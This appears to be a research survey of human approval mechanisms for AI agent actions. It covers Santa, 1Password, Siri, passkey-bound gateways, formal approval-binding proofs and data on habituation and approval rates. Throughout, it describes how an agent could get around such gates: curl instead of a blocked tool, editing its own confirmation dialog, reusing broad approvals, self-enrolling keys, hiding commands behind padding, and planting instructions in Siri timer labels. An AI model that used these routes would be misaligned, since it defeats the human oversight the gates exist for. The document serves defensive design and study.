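By default, Santa prompts every time a matching program starts. A company can instead set a cooldown, during which one confirmation covers further launches. The guide suggests 60 minutes for `kubectl exec`, which runs commands inside live server software. With that setting, a developer could touch the sensor at 2:00 to look at a log, and an agent could use `kubectl exec` to delete customer records at 2:45 without a new prompt.

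A program can also keep running long after the user approved its launch. A newer recipe from North Pole Security requires Touch ID and then quits the program 30 minutes after it started. A second launch within that period doesn't extend the deadline. The recipe needs Santa 2026.8 or later.

Santa enforces its rules from outside the programs it controls, so an agent can't skip the prompt by editing its own code. But if the shop's rule covers only the deployment tool, an agent with the deployment credentials could send the same request to the server with curl, a common tool for making web requests. The guide shows how to block curl when a coding agent launches it, but the security team would have to anticipate every such route unless the check were on the deployment server.

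The shop would also need to keep Santa up to date. Versions older than 2026.1 can't show the Touch ID prompt, so they either allow or block the program, depending on the rule. If the rule allows it, a deployment could go through without confirmation on a laptop running an older version. Santa logs the results of its Touch ID checks, so a security team could count refusals on its own Macs, but North Pole Security publishes no totals.

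### 1Password: one approval for a whole account

1Password's command-line tool, `op`, lets other programs read stored secrets. When a coding agent runs `op read` to get a database password, the 1Password app asks the developer to approve. On a Mac the developer can use Touch ID or an Apple Watch, or the device password if biometrics aren't available. Linux uses a polkit prompt, and Windows uses Windows Hello.

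The dialog shows the name of the 1Password account and the program that will get access, such as the terminal app iTerm2. According to 1Password's documentation, the approval covers the whole account. It expires after ten minutes without a request from that terminal window, or after twelve hours at most. Locking 1Password or running `op signout` ends it sooner.

Each new request restarts the ten-minute period. An agent that reads a secret every nine minutes could therefore make about 80 more requests over twelve hours after a single touch, and the requests don't have to be for the same secret. On macOS and Linux, the approval also covers other programs started from the same terminal window, including a malicious package that the agent installs. On Windows, a command in a sub-shell (a second shell started from the first) needs its own approval.

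Users of AI agents began to complain about 1Password's Touch ID dialog in 2026. In July, bep (2026) described letting Claude run an `op read` command in *Add some more context to the Touch ID modal*. The dialog named the terminal app, Ghostty, but not the command or the item Claude requested. In August, another user in the thread pointed out that a request from an attacker's package would look identical. 1Password's staff agreed that more context would help people make informed decisions and filed a feature request.

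nils (2026), in *Feature request*, reported a similar problem from a company whose engineers run maintenance scripts on production systems. AI agents increasingly write and run these scripts. The prompt reads "Allow Code to get CLI access", where "Code" is the editor VS Code, and doesn't show which secret the script will read.

The company tried to fix this with its own dialog, which listed the items before calling `op`. But the dialog's code was in the repository the agent was editing. The agent could change the item names in the dialog, or skip the dialog and call `op` directly. nils concluded that only 1Password's own prompt was out of the agent's reach.

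In October, another user in the thread explained why showing the item wouldn't be enough. Approving access to a read-only key for Google's search statistics is very different from approving access to the security codes for an Amazon cloud account. If the dialog named only the search key but approval still opened the whole 1Password account, the dialog would falsely reassure the user. 1Password's staff added these comments to the feature request. On October 28, users were still asking for the change.

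An earlier complaint suggests that uninformative prompts can lead people to approve requests without checking them. In *Show the requested credential*, nbio (2026) writes that they had set up 1Password partly to catch malicious programs, but often ran several agents at once and couldn't tell their requests apart. By May, nbio was getting into the habit of "spamming 'Accept' blindly". This is one person's account of their own habit, and nobody in the thread reports a theft.

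The developer Kovyrin also had trouble telling requests apart and built an open-source tool, Agent Secret, to give approvals more context. According to *Making 1Password accessible to coding agents*, it works only on macOS with 1Password and handles single commands, not long shell sessions.

1Password already offers a narrower approval for SSH keys. Its SSH agent, a program that manages login keys and is unrelated to AI, shows which application is requesting which key. By default, the approval covers that application and key until 1Password locks or quits. Users can instead approve each request separately or have approvals last 4, 12 or 24 hours. They can also approve a key for all applications, which removes most of the benefit of naming the application in the prompt. Requests from background windows may show only a dot on the 1Password icon instead of opening a dialog.

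### 1Password for Claude: a list of logins

1Password offers a more informative prompt when Claude, Anthropic's AI model, needs to sign in to a website. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes the feature as a beta for paying users of Claude's Mac app. The user sees which login Claude is requesting and can approve it, choose a different one or refuse. They then confirm the choice with a biometric check.

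1Password first checks the Claude app's code signature to confirm that the app comes from Anthropic. Claude can attach a short reason to each request, but 1Password treats it as an unverified claim and displays it as plain text so that an agent can't use it to imitate part of 1Password's interface. After approval, 1Password fills in the password on the website without showing it to Claude.

The approval covers only the selected logins and ends with that agent session. 1Password also deletes its temporary copy of the logins within nine hours. It warns that malware running under the user's own account could still interfere with these protections.

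With 1Password, the user approves Claude's login but not each action Claude takes afterward. Suppose the shop's owner lets Claude sign in to a payment provider to download a sales report. If the account can also issue refunds, Claude could issue one in the same session without a new prompt from 1Password. The payment provider would have to request its own confirmation for the refund.

1Password asks users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to approve a tool for one Environment, a named group of secrets. It doesn't prompt again for that tool and Environment until the app locks. Codex can add secrets to the Environment, but the tool never returns their values to Codex.

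In October 2026, 1Password (2026) announced a broader product for personal agents, with partners including Meta and OpenAI. Users see which login an agent needs and why, and approve the request on their own device. The announcement includes praise from the partners but no data on how people respond to the prompts.

### Apple: confirming actions that Siri takes

Apps can let Siri carry out actions, such as deleting pictures in a photo app, through a system called App Intents. Siri's language model chooses which action to use, so an attacker could try to manipulate that choice through prompt injection.

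*Secure your app*, a talk from Apple's 2026 developer conference, describes how the system decides whether to ask the user before starting an action. Apple assigns each action a level of risk based on its possible effects. Deleting data counts as high risk, and sending data elsewhere or changing shared content can too. The system combines this level with information about the current situation. If the overall risk is high, it asks the user to confirm, and if the user declines, the action doesn't start.

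Whether an action is risky can depend on the situation. Even setting a kitchen timer can be risky, because Siri can give the timer a label, and an attacker could use the label to store hidden instructions. Siri would then read them later when the user asked for a list of timers. For this reason, Apple doesn't fully exempt timers from confirmation.

Developers can't rely on Siri's automatic confirmation for every action. An Apple engineer writes in *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX* that Siri "may automatically confirm" actions with side effects when an app uses Apple's predefined action types. A developer who wants to be sure can call the function described in Apple's *requestConfirmation()*, which prompts the user to confirm or cancel. Cancelling returns an error that stops the action unless the app ignores the error.

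Apple handles authentication separately from this confirmation, which is not a biometric check. Developers set an *IntentAuthenticationPolicy* for each action, with three options: the action can run even on a locked device, it requires authentication, or it requires the user to unlock the device that runs it. Apple's predefined action types come with a default policy, which developers can only make stricter.

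The policy mainly protects against someone who picks up a locked phone and talks to Siri. If the owner has already unlocked the phone, a manipulated Siri request may satisfy the policy without further authentication. An app that wants a fingerprint for each refund would have to request it itself, for example by signing the refund's details with a protected key.

Developers who build their own agents with Apple's Foundation Models framework can add a confirmation check in one place. The framework runs a function called `onToolCall` before the agent uses any tool, and the tool doesn't run if the function returns an error. Apple's example asks for confirmation before an agent orders tea. The developer has to write the confirmation step, which could include a fingerprint prompt.

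Some developers want Apple to add stronger controls. *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a forum question from June 2026, asks how an app can require a biometric check for sensitive actions and keep a record of what Siri did. An Apple engineer referred the developer to another part of the forum. *Enhancement*, posted in August, requests a system-wide check before Siri's actions, with local records of each decision. Its author makes a similar tool for coding agents. *Pre-Effectuation Execution Finality for Siri and App Intents* proposes separating permission to start an action, such as a payment, from permission for it to take effect. These posts don't indicate that Apple plans to add such controls.

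### How the approvals compare

| System | What one approval covers | What the user sees | Alternatives to a fingerprint | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voight-Kampff | One code review | Repository, pull request and commit | None described | One use, within a short time limit |
| Santa | The start of a program that matches a rule | A message from the security team | Apple Watch | One launch, or a cooldown that the company sets |
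| 1Password command-line tool | Every item in one account | The account and the terminal app | Apple Watch or device password on a Mac | Ten minutes after the last request, up to 12 hours |
| 1Password SSH agent | One SSH key, usually for one application | The application and the key | Account password | Until 1Password locks, by default; users can require approval for every request |
| 1Password for Claude | The selected logins | The logins and the agent's reason | None described | One agent session, up to nine hours |
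| Siri confirmation through App Intents | One action in an app | A request to confirm or cancel | No fingerprint involved | One run of the action |

Only Voight-Kampff's prompt identifies which version of the code the reviewer is approving. If merging the tax fix also deploys it, that one approval could be enough. If deployment is a separate step, the company needs another check on the deployment server, because an agent might try to deploy a version that nobody has reviewed.

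Shorter approvals would make the other systems safer but interrupt the developer more often. A shop that uses Santa could leave the cooldown off for deployments and allow one for less risky commands. It could make the same distinction with SSH keys by requiring approval for every request. 1Password's documentation describes no equivalent setting for `op`, but the shop can limit the damage by giving agents a separate 1Password account that contains only the secrets they need and no production credentials.

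## Formal analysis: why presence does not prove approval of a specific action

In Tempo's system, a reviewer reads the name of a commit but signs a request identifier. Only the server's records connect the two. Designers of signing systems aim for a stronger property, "what you see is what you sign", in which the signature covers exactly what the signer saw on the screen.

This is hard to achieve when the signer has to use a screen that somebody else controls. Breckenridge and colleagues trace the problem to 1990s research on using smart cards with untrusted terminals. A card without a display signs whatever the terminal sends it. A developer whose laptop runs an AI agent can be in the same position, because the signing chip has no screen of its own and the agent may control the window that displays "Deploy the sales tax fix".

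### The European payment rule

The best-known legal version of this property is dynamic linking, a requirement in the European Commission's 2018 technical standards for payments. As Kodathala and colleagues summarize them, the standards tie the authentication code for a remote payment to its amount and payee. The payer must see both while authenticating, and a change to either must invalidate the code.

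Suppose a customer of the online shop approves a payment of 80 euros with a code tied to that amount and recipient. Malware on the customer's laptop can't use the code to send 800 euros or to pay somebody else, as it could with a general login code.

The Commission proposed a new payment services regulation in 2023, so a company should check its legal duties in the current text instead of the 2018 wording.

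Payments are also an easy case, because two fields capture most of what the payer cares about. A deployment involves a version of the code, a set of servers, their configuration and perhaps a database change. A dialog that showed only the version and the servers could be accurate and still omit a harmful configuration or database change.

### How a passkey can sign an action it doesn't show

A passkey signs whatever challenge a website sends, which is normally a random number. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called Agent Step-Up that calculates the challenge from the action instead. If the shop used it, the tax fix would go through these steps:

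1. The agent sends its deployment request to the gateway, which runs on a separate machine.
2. The gateway rewrites the request in a standard form, stores it and calculates its hash, called the digest.
3. The gateway combines the digest with an approval identifier and a random number, and hashes them to produce the challenge.
4. The developer opens the gateway's approval page on their phone. The page shows a card that describes the stored request.
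5. The developer provides a fingerprint, and the phone's passkey signs the challenge.
6. The gateway checks the signature. When the agent asks to go ahead, the gateway runs the request it stored in step 2. If the agent submits different details at this point, the gateway refuses.

As formulas, the two hashes are:

digest = SHA-256(action in standard form)

challenge = SHA-256(label, digest, approval identifier, random number, grant digest)

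The grant digest is empty unless the developer has ticked a box that allows similar actions later.

The standard form is necessary because software can write the same request in several ways, for example with its fields in a different order, and each would have a different digest. Kodathala and colleagues tested a similar design from Microsoft and found that three of five sample decimal numbers would also give a different digest in a checker written in another programming language. That mismatch could block a valid approval, but it wouldn't let a wrong one through.

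The gateway also has to keep the fields of the challenge separate. If it joined them end to end, an identifier of "12" followed by "3" would produce the same text as "1" followed by "23", and one signature could be valid for two different requests.

The passkey never displays the challenge, and the developer couldn't interpret the hash if it did. Everything the developer reads comes from the page. If the page described the tax fix but passed on the challenge for deleting the customer database, the passkey would produce a valid signature for the deletion. The signature proves that the key signed a particular digest, but the shop must also trust the page to conclude that the developer approved the action.

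### A laptop that the agent controls

Breckenridge and colleagues, whose experiments got agents past existing approval gates, study what a server can verify without trusting the laptop at all. They call a gate "inalienable" if it still works on a compromised machine, because the agent can't take the decision away from the human.

Their model has up to four parties:

- The human reads requests and approves or ignores them.
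- The platform is the computer where the agent runs. The agent controls it completely, including everything it displays and sends.
- The service carries out the action. It is honest and does exactly what the human approved.
- The trusted entity is a device or place outside the agent's control, such as a phone, a secure chip or a bank branch. Not every system has one.

For the shop, these are the developer, the laptop, the deployment server and perhaps the developer's phone. The developer can't contact the server directly, so every message passes through either the laptop or the trusted entity.

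In this model of an approval protocol, the server receives a verification key, *vk*, at enrollment. When a user approves a message *m*, such as "Deploy version 4.2 to production", the server receives a proof, *π*. It then runs Verify(*vk*, *m*, *π*), which returns 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't.

The protocol must satisfy two requirements. Completeness means that if everybody follows the protocol and the human approves *m*, the server ends up with a valid proof. This excludes systems that are safe only because they refuse everything. Approval-binding concerns an attacker who controls the laptop and can start as many requests as they like:

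if Verify(*vk*, *m*, *π*) = 1 for any *m* and *π* the attacker can produce, then the human saw a request for *m* and approved it.

The definition also covers enrollment, so a protocol fails if the agent can register its own key. It doesn't cover replay. An attacker who submits the same valid proof twice hasn't violated approval-binding, because the human did approve that message. The researchers leave replay prevention to the application, which can put a fresh random number in each message.

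### Why the laptop alone can't be enough

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol can meet both requirements with only the human, the platform and the service. The proof describes an attack that works against every such protocol:

1. Malware on the laptop runs a simulated developer, a program that responds in the way the protocol tells the real developer to respond.
2. During enrollment, the malware passes every message meant for the developer to the simulation.
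3. The malware requests a deployment, and the simulation approves it.
4. The server receives exactly what it would have received from a real developer who approved.
5. Because the protocol is complete, the server has to accept the proof. The real developer never saw the request, so the protocol isn't approval-binding.

Neither better wording in the dialog nor a more complicated puzzle can prevent this. The result would hold even if the developer could calculate signatures in their head, because the malware has access to everything the developer sees and could do the same calculation.

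The theorem assumes that the developer and the server share no secret at the start. A password wouldn't help for long, since malware on the laptop could record it the first time the developer typed it.

Malware can't simulate a finger on a fingerprint reader connected to a secure chip. In the model, the reader and the chip count as a trusted entity inside the laptop, but adding a trusted entity isn't sufficient by itself.

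### What the trusted device needs

A trusted device needs a protected link to the human and another to the server. The researchers prove that a secure protocol exists if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- Human and device: the device can show the human something that the attacker can't read, or the human can send the device something that the attacker can't forge.
- Device and server: the device can send the server something that the attacker can't forge, or the server can send the device something that the attacker can't read.

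The first condition allows for a device with a private screen and no buttons. The device could display "Deploy version 4.2" with a new random code, and the developer would type both into the laptop. The laptop would pass them to the device, which would sign only if they matched its records. Malware could invent a request, but it wouldn't know the code. The proof assumes that random codes can't be guessed, so a real device would need long codes or a strict limit on attempts.

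Most products instead let the human confirm something the attacker can't forge. Whether that works depends on the display and the input together.

A display is trusted if the attacker can't imitate it or cover it with another window. An input is trusted if software can't operate it. A touchscreen on a phone that an agent controls is not a trusted input, because accessibility tools can tap and type. A fingerprint sensor is trusted if it sends its reading straight to secure hardware.

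A fingerprint doesn't prove approval of a specific action because it conveys only one bit, a yes. If the display is untrusted, malware can attach the developer's genuine yes to a different action. The researchers conclude that a trusted confirmation with an untrusted, readable display gives no more protection than having neither.

A device with a trusted keypad avoids the problem without a trusted display, because the human can type the message into it. Typing the message is practical when it consists of an amount and an account number, but hardly when it describes a software deployment.

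The key protects the link to the server. The server needs attestation to rule out a key that malware registered. The attestation also has to show whether anyone can extract the key from the device, which matters if the server doesn't trust the user.

### Users who want the agent to approve for them

A busy user might prefer to let the agent approve its own requests, so Breckenridge and colleagues define two levels of protection. A device provides the weak version if the conditions hold when the human uses it as intended, and the strong version if they hold even when the human tries to hand approval over to the agent.

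The card readers that some banks issue for online payments provide only the weak version. The customer inserts a bank card, enters a PIN and the payment details, and types the resulting code into a computer. The reader has its own screen and keypad, so malware can't change the details. But a customer could leave the card in a reader connected to the computer and tell the agent the PIN. The bank would then receive valid codes for payments that no human had approved.

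A cryptocurrency wallet has a similar weakness if its signing key can be restored from a recovery phrase, because the owner could give the phrase to an agent. The strong version requires that the key stay in the device and that the user be unable to turn off the button press or fingerprint requirement.

The strong version matters when an organization has to show that people actually approve an agent's actions. With it, the developer can still approve a harmful deployment, but can't plausibly claim that the agent faked the approval. If the developer owns the business and answers to nobody, the weak version may be enough.

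Even the strong version assumes that the agent cannot physically press buttons. The researchers acknowledge that a determined user could build a machine to press them, but they consider having to build one a significant barrier.

### Applying the conditions to real devices

A screenless security key, such as a YubiKey, has a trusted touch sensor and an attested key that can't leave the device. It still fails both versions because it relies on the laptop to describe the action. These devices work well for logging in, where the user has little to check, but not for approving one deployment among several on a compromised laptop.

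Adding a screen can fix this. The Wultra Talisman, a USB device that banks and companies issue, provides the strong version because it shows the action from the WebAuthn challenge on its own display and signs only after the user enters a PIN on its keypad.

A phone app with a per-use biometric key can also qualify, but the key isn't enough by itself. Breckenridge and colleagues examined the approval app Duo Mobile in its strongest configuration, with the biometric check required and the alternatives turned off. Even assuming that the app signs what it displays, they found that it failed because the service receives no evidence that the key belongs to the genuine app. An agent that reads the activation code on the laptop's screen could therefore enroll its own key.

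Ledger's hardware wallets have their own screens, physical controls and attested keys. They can provide the strong version, but only with an app written for this purpose. The app controls what the wallet displays and signs, and none of the apps that Ledger ships displays an approval message and signs it with the attested key.

Breckenridge and colleagues didn't assess Tempo's laptop prompt, but their conditions suggest that it provides neither version if an agent controls the whole Mac. The fingerprint reader is a trusted input and the key can't leave the Secure Enclave, but the dialog appears on the Mac's own screen, where the agent could falsify it. Tempo's account also doesn't mention attestation when an employee enrolls a key.

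The result looks better if the agent has only the user's ordinary permissions. macOS still draws the dialog, and if Tempo's client is intact, the reviewer sees the right commit. But the server has no evidence that the reviewer saw the right commit.

| Device | Display | Input | Attested key | Version provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenless security key | Untrusted | Trusted | Yes | Neither |
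| Wultra Talisman | Trusted | Trusted | Yes | Strong |
| Duo Mobile, strongest configuration | Trusted | Trusted | No evidence for the service | Neither |
| Ledger wallet with a purpose-built app | Trusted | Trusted | Yes | Strong |
| Bank card reader | Trusted | Trusted | The bank installs the key itself | Weak |
| Tempo's prompt on a compromised Mac (inferred) | Untrusted | Trusted | None described | Neither |

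### Countersign: a phone as the trusted device

Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype called Countersign to show that ordinary phones can meet the conditions. It has apps for Android, iOS and Ledger wallets, each with a core of about 150 lines of code, and the researchers tested all three on real devices.

On Android, the app first creates a signing key in the phone's secure hardware and requires the user to authenticate each time the key is used. It then sends the server the key's certificate chain, which also identifies the app that created the key.

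The server also checks Google's Play Integrity service, which reports whether the phone runs unmodified Android and whether the app matches the one on Google Play. Countersign requests a new report for every approval.

To approve the tax fix, the developer reads the message in the app and touches the sensor. The app blocks other apps from drawing over the approval screen and checks that nothing covers its window. The key then signs the exact text that the app displayed.

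The phone's secure hardware can verify that a fingerprint matched, but not what was on the screen. The connection between the two depends on the app and the operating system. The integrity report describes the phone's state at its last startup, so an attacker who took over the operating system after that could show one message and use the key to sign another.

The guarantees are weaker on an iPhone. Apple's App Attest service can confirm that a key belongs to the genuine Countersign app, but that key can't require Face ID before each use. Countersign therefore creates a second key in the Secure Enclave that does require Face ID, and uses the App Attest key to authenticate it. The server can verify which app created the signing key, but must rely on the app's claim that the key requires a biometric.

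App Attest also doesn't reveal whether the phone is jailbroken, meaning that someone has removed Apple's restrictions on its software. Apple issues the attestation only once per key, so the server can't refresh it later. The iPhone version provides strong protection only if the operating system is intact, which the server has to assume.

The now-deprecated Android Protected Confirmation avoided this dependence on the operating system. An isolated environment on the phone's processor drew the prompt and signed the message together with a hash of what it had displayed, so the server could detect if a compromised operating system had changed the text. Breckenridge and colleagues say the feature was deprecated because few apps used it and it was expensive to maintain. They want phone makers to bring back this kind of prompt and Apple to let servers verify that a key requires a biometric.

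The Ledger version doesn't rely on a phone's operating system being secure, because the agent can't run code on the wallet. But the shop would have to buy a wallet for each developer, and long descriptions are awkward to read on a small screen.

Countersign has no way to recover a lost key, because an agent could obtain a backup. A developer who loses their phone has to enroll a new one.

### What machine-checked proofs add

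Breckenridge and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand, while Kodathala and colleagues checked theirs with Tamarin, a program that takes a description of a protocol and either proves a statement about it or finds an attack. Tamarin can cover an unlimited number of sessions, so the analysis includes an attacker who combines messages from hundreds of approvals.

Three of the properties they define bear directly on approving a specific action:

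- Effect binding: if an action runs under an approval, its digest must equal the digest in that approval, and the user's signature must cover it.
- Single use: each approval has a random number and an expiry time, and allows at most one execution.
- Trusted rendering: trusted code produces everything on the card from the action itself, except for one area labeled as the agent's unverified explanation. Two different actions must never produce the same card.

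Popular tools for building agents often lack the first two. The researchers could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms, and in four of them another party could change what ran after the approval. In two of these, LangGraph and Agno, anyone who could resume a paused agent could substitute new details and send "approve". In five mechanisms, an approved action ran twice if somebody restored the agent to an earlier saved state.

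An agent might put 3,000 blank characters in front of a harmful command to push it off the screen, so Agent Step-Up's trusted rendering replaces them with a short marker showing how many there were. It also puts quotation marks around text so that the word "true" doesn't look like the logical value true, and lists every recipient of a message in the card's title.

The Tamarin analysis of Agent Step-Up and several weaker designs covered 53 statements, and all of them came out as expected. Some of these were statements that the researchers expected to be false. They removed one assumption at a time from the model, and Tamarin found an attack in each case:

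| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The human decides from the trusted part of the card | The agent writes "send 5 to alice" for a payment of 500 to an attacker, and the human believes the explanation |
| Only the device's owner can register the first key | The agent registers its own key and approves its own actions |
| The page shows the card that matches the challenge | The page shows one action and gets a signature for another |

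Proving single use needs none of the three assumptions. Proving that the user's key signed the digest of the action needs only the assumption about registration, and proving that the human approved the action needs all three.

If enrollment was secure, an auditor who later checks the shop's records could therefore establish which deployment the developer's key signed. To conclude that the developer approved that deployment, the auditor would also have to believe that the page described it accurately and that the developer read that description.

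The assumption about the page corresponds to Breckenridge's requirement for a trusted display. Kodathala and colleagues assume the page and the phone are trustworthy, while Countersign collects evidence about the app and the phone's operating system. Agent Step-Up is easier to deploy because it uses an ordinary passkey and a web page. That may be a sensible trade-off for a shop that mainly worries about an agent on the laptop, since the agent has no access to the gateway or the phone.

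The proofs apply to a simplified model of the protocol that leaves out expiry times and any free text that a user's standing permission lets an agent vary. The researchers also assume that different actions always produce different cards, which they checked in the real software with automated tests.

### Other proposals

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator combines advance permission with approval of individual actions. The human first uses a passkey to sign a mandate that lists the services an agent may use, what it may do there, when the permission expires, and which actions need a new approval. For those actions, a background process sends a summary to the human's device. The passkey signs a hash that covers the action, the service's address and challenge, and a counter that increases with each use.

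The shop's mandate might let the agent run tests freely but require approval for each production deployment. The signature would then apply to the tax fix alone. An ordinary passkey doesn't display what it signs, so the design still depends on the software that shows the summary. Ganesan hasn't built a full implementation, and the security analysis is informal, with a formal one planned.

In iProov's protocol, the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS), a provider asserts that a person approved the action, according to McConvey. This suggests that the server would have to trust the provider's assertion, whereas with a passkey it can check a signature from the user's own key. A provider could add checks that a passkey lacks, but it would also be another party that could make a mistake or be attacked.

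HAPS is still experimental. The version on GitHub includes procedural rules, test data and a partial implementation, according to Gadgets Magazine's *iProov publishes HAPS framework for human approval of AI agent actions* (2026). In October, iProov (2026) launched what it calls the first service to comply with the specification.

Some proposals establish who delegated a task but not whether that person approved each action. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) combines a new scan of the user's face with the agent's identity and the limits of its task in a token that the agent carries. An identity service can recover the agent's details only if the scan in the token is close enough to the user's stored face data. On a standard set of face images, the best configuration accepted 96% of genuine matches and no false ones.

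Such a token could show that the developer gave the agent permission to work on the shop's deployments. The agent could then make many deployments under that permission, and the face scan wouldn't show whether the developer had seen any of them. The researchers suggest asking for a new delegation before critical tasks, which would bring the design closer to per-action approval.

Proof that the user is a real, unique person has the same limitation. World, a company that verifies people by scanning their irises, offers a package that makes agents obtain a proof of personhood before they act. Breckenridge and colleagues found that the agent writes the description the user reads in World's app, and that the proof doesn't cover this description.

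### Attention, understanding and coercion

Approval-binding guarantees that the human saw a request and said yes, whatever their reason. In the model, the attacker chooses the human's answers, and a protocol is secure if the server accepts only the messages that received a yes. Under this definition, a developer who touches the sensor out of habit has approved the action just as much as one who spent an hour reviewing it.

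The signature is also valid if the developer was coerced, whether somebody threatened them or a manager ordered them to approve a deployment they consider unsafe. A company could make coercion harder by requiring a second person's approval, but the signatures still wouldn't show whether either person acted freely.

Even with a trusted display, users may not understand everything they are approving, because the message can leave out an unrelated change in the same build. Showing all the changed code would be more complete, but nobody can review thousands of lines on a wallet's screen. The shop has to choose which facts to include, and neither set of proofs can show that it chose the right ones.

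The model treats each message separately, so a developer can carefully approve every step and still get a bad result. Suppose the developer approves three actions: taking the shop offline, updating the database and putting the shop back online. Malware on the laptop can deliver the first two approvals and block the third. Every action that ran had a valid approval, but the developer never agreed to leave the shop offline. A single approval for the whole sequence would prevent this if the server carried out either all the steps or none.

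Breckenridge and colleagues also assume that the server already knows which person has the enrolled device. If the developer hands an unlocked Ledger wallet to a colleague, the wallet can show that a human approved the deployment, but not which one. Requiring a biometric check for every approval narrows the possible approvers to the people enrolled on the device. Experiments would be needed to find out whether those people read what they approve.

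## Experiments and usage data: whether approvers notice what they approve

Security researchers have studied for years whether people read browser warnings and other dialogs before answering them. Data on how people respond to requests from AI agents began to appear in 2026. Most of it comes from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent and used the data to argue for showing fewer prompts.

### Attention falls with repetition

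People respond less to something the more often they encounter it, an effect called habituation. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) reports that most earlier quantitative studies of security notifications found that people dismiss them too often. Some researchers attributed this to habituation or to misunderstanding the warning.

In *How polymorphic warnings reduce habituation in the brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure habituation as volunteers viewed the same security warnings several times. Activity in visual processing areas of the brain dropped sharply on the second viewing and kept falling. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) cites this as evidence that repeated warnings lose people's attention. A person who barely looks at a dialog can't check its details, though a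 weaker brain response doesn't prove that someone will make a bad decision.

In 2017 the same research group followed people over a five-day working week and added eye tracking. Attention partly recovered between days but still declined over the week. A developer who approves prompts every day may therefore be less attentive on Friday than on Monday.

Both studies found that warnings held attention longer if their appearance kept changing. The benefit may not last, since *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, reports that people eventually get used to the changing warnings too. The technique is also a poor fit for presence prompts, because the operating system draws most of the dialog and because users would find it harder to recognize a fake if the real prompt looked different every day.

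Habituation to one dialog can spread to others that look similar, an effect that *Misinformation Warning Labels* (2021) calls generalization. This is a particular problem for fingerprint prompts, because a Mac uses nearly the same dialog for a password manager, a system setting and a deployment. The online shop might request only one fingerprint a week for deployments, but a developer who touches the sensor 40 times a day for other reasons may already have stopped reading the dialog.

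### Making people use the important detail

Some dialogs require people to do something with the information before they can continue. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) tested whether this still works after many repetitions. Participants answered the same dialog repeatedly until the text in one field changed, and the researchers counted how many people responded to the change.

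With an ordinary dialog, the proportion of people who noticed the change after heavy repetition was about a third of the proportion after light repetition. More people noticed when the dialog made them wait before dismissing it. With the two designs that made people interact with the field containing the important text, more repetition didn't reduce the proportion who noticed.

A delay can also help. *SoK* describes an experiment by Petelka and colleagues in which people had to wait a few seconds before they could click a link in an email. They fell for fewer phishing links, but the wait slowed their work.

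For the tax fix, the deployment tool could ask the developer to type the version number before it opens the fingerprint prompt, so the developer would have to look at the number at least once. Typing it takes a few seconds, which is acceptable for a deployment but would be irritating for every command an agent runs. This check wouldn't help if malware controlled the window and displayed a false version number.

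Research on User Account Control, the older Windows prompt for administrator rights, suggests that people also need to understand what a dialog is for. *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?* (Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov, 2010) studied 45 people through computer tasks and interviews, and concluded that 69% didn't use User Account Control correctly. All 45 worked in an administrator account, and 91% didn't know the benefits of an account with fewer rights or the risks of one with more. The study covered Windows Vista and Windows 7, where administrators normally approved the prompt by clicking a button, so the result may not apply to the newer prompts that use Windows Hello.

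### Whether a fingerprint makes people read more

A fingerprint prompt could make people more careful because it interrupts typing and requires a different movement, or less careful because many people make that movement all day to unlock things.

*User-to-PC Authentication Through Confirmation on Mobile Devices* (2025) compared biometric confirmation with a simple tap, but it measured speed and ease of use, not whether people noticed what they approved. Participants in the experiment logged in to a PC by confirming the request on a smartwatch or phone. On the watch, a login took 4.5 seconds on average with a tap and 4.6 seconds with biometric verification. Phone confirmations averaged 7.0 seconds, partly because people had to unlock the phone first. Biometric verification made no noticeable difference to how easy people found the process.

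A tenth of a second isn't enough time to read a deployment request, so the gesture probably doesn't get people to read by slowing them down. It might still affect attention in other ways. To test that, researchers would need to have some people confirm with a fingerprint and others with a click, and change an important detail partway through. None of the studies of people in this section did this, so a company shouldn't assume that switching from a button to Touch ID will make its developers read more carefully.

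### What a high approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported a figure of 97% and suggested that many people were approving by reflex.

The approval rate can't establish this, because it also depends on how many requests deserve a refusal. If 3% of an agent's requests are unwanted, a perfect reviewer will approve exactly 97%. In general:

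approval rate = (1 − *u*)(1 − *f*) + *u* × *m*

Here *u* is the share of requests that the user wouldn't want, *f* is the share of good requests refused by mistake, and *m* is the share of unwanted requests approved by mistake.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 100 of them are unwanted, and reviewers never refuse a wanted one. The table compares a careful reviewer with a careless one.

| Reviewer | Unwanted requests approved | Overall approval rate |
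|---|---|---|
| Careful: misses 5% of unwanted requests | 5 of 100 | 99.05% |
| Careless: misses 86% of unwanted requests | 86 of 100 | 99.86% |

The careless reviewer lets through 17 times as many unwanted actions, but their approval rates differ by less than one percentage point. So the rise from 93% to 97% doesn't show that people became less careful. The agent might have improved, or users might have changed which actions need approval.

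Anthropic supports its interpretation by noting that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests. This means that people don't approve everything Claude shows them. But users are also invited to suggest changes to a plan, and they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. They would find little to disagree with in a request to list the files in a folder.

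### Experienced users approve more automatically

Many people reduce the number of prompts themselves. In Anthropic's data for June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

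Automatic approval also becomes more common with experience. According to The Decoder's report on usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users fully auto-approved about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

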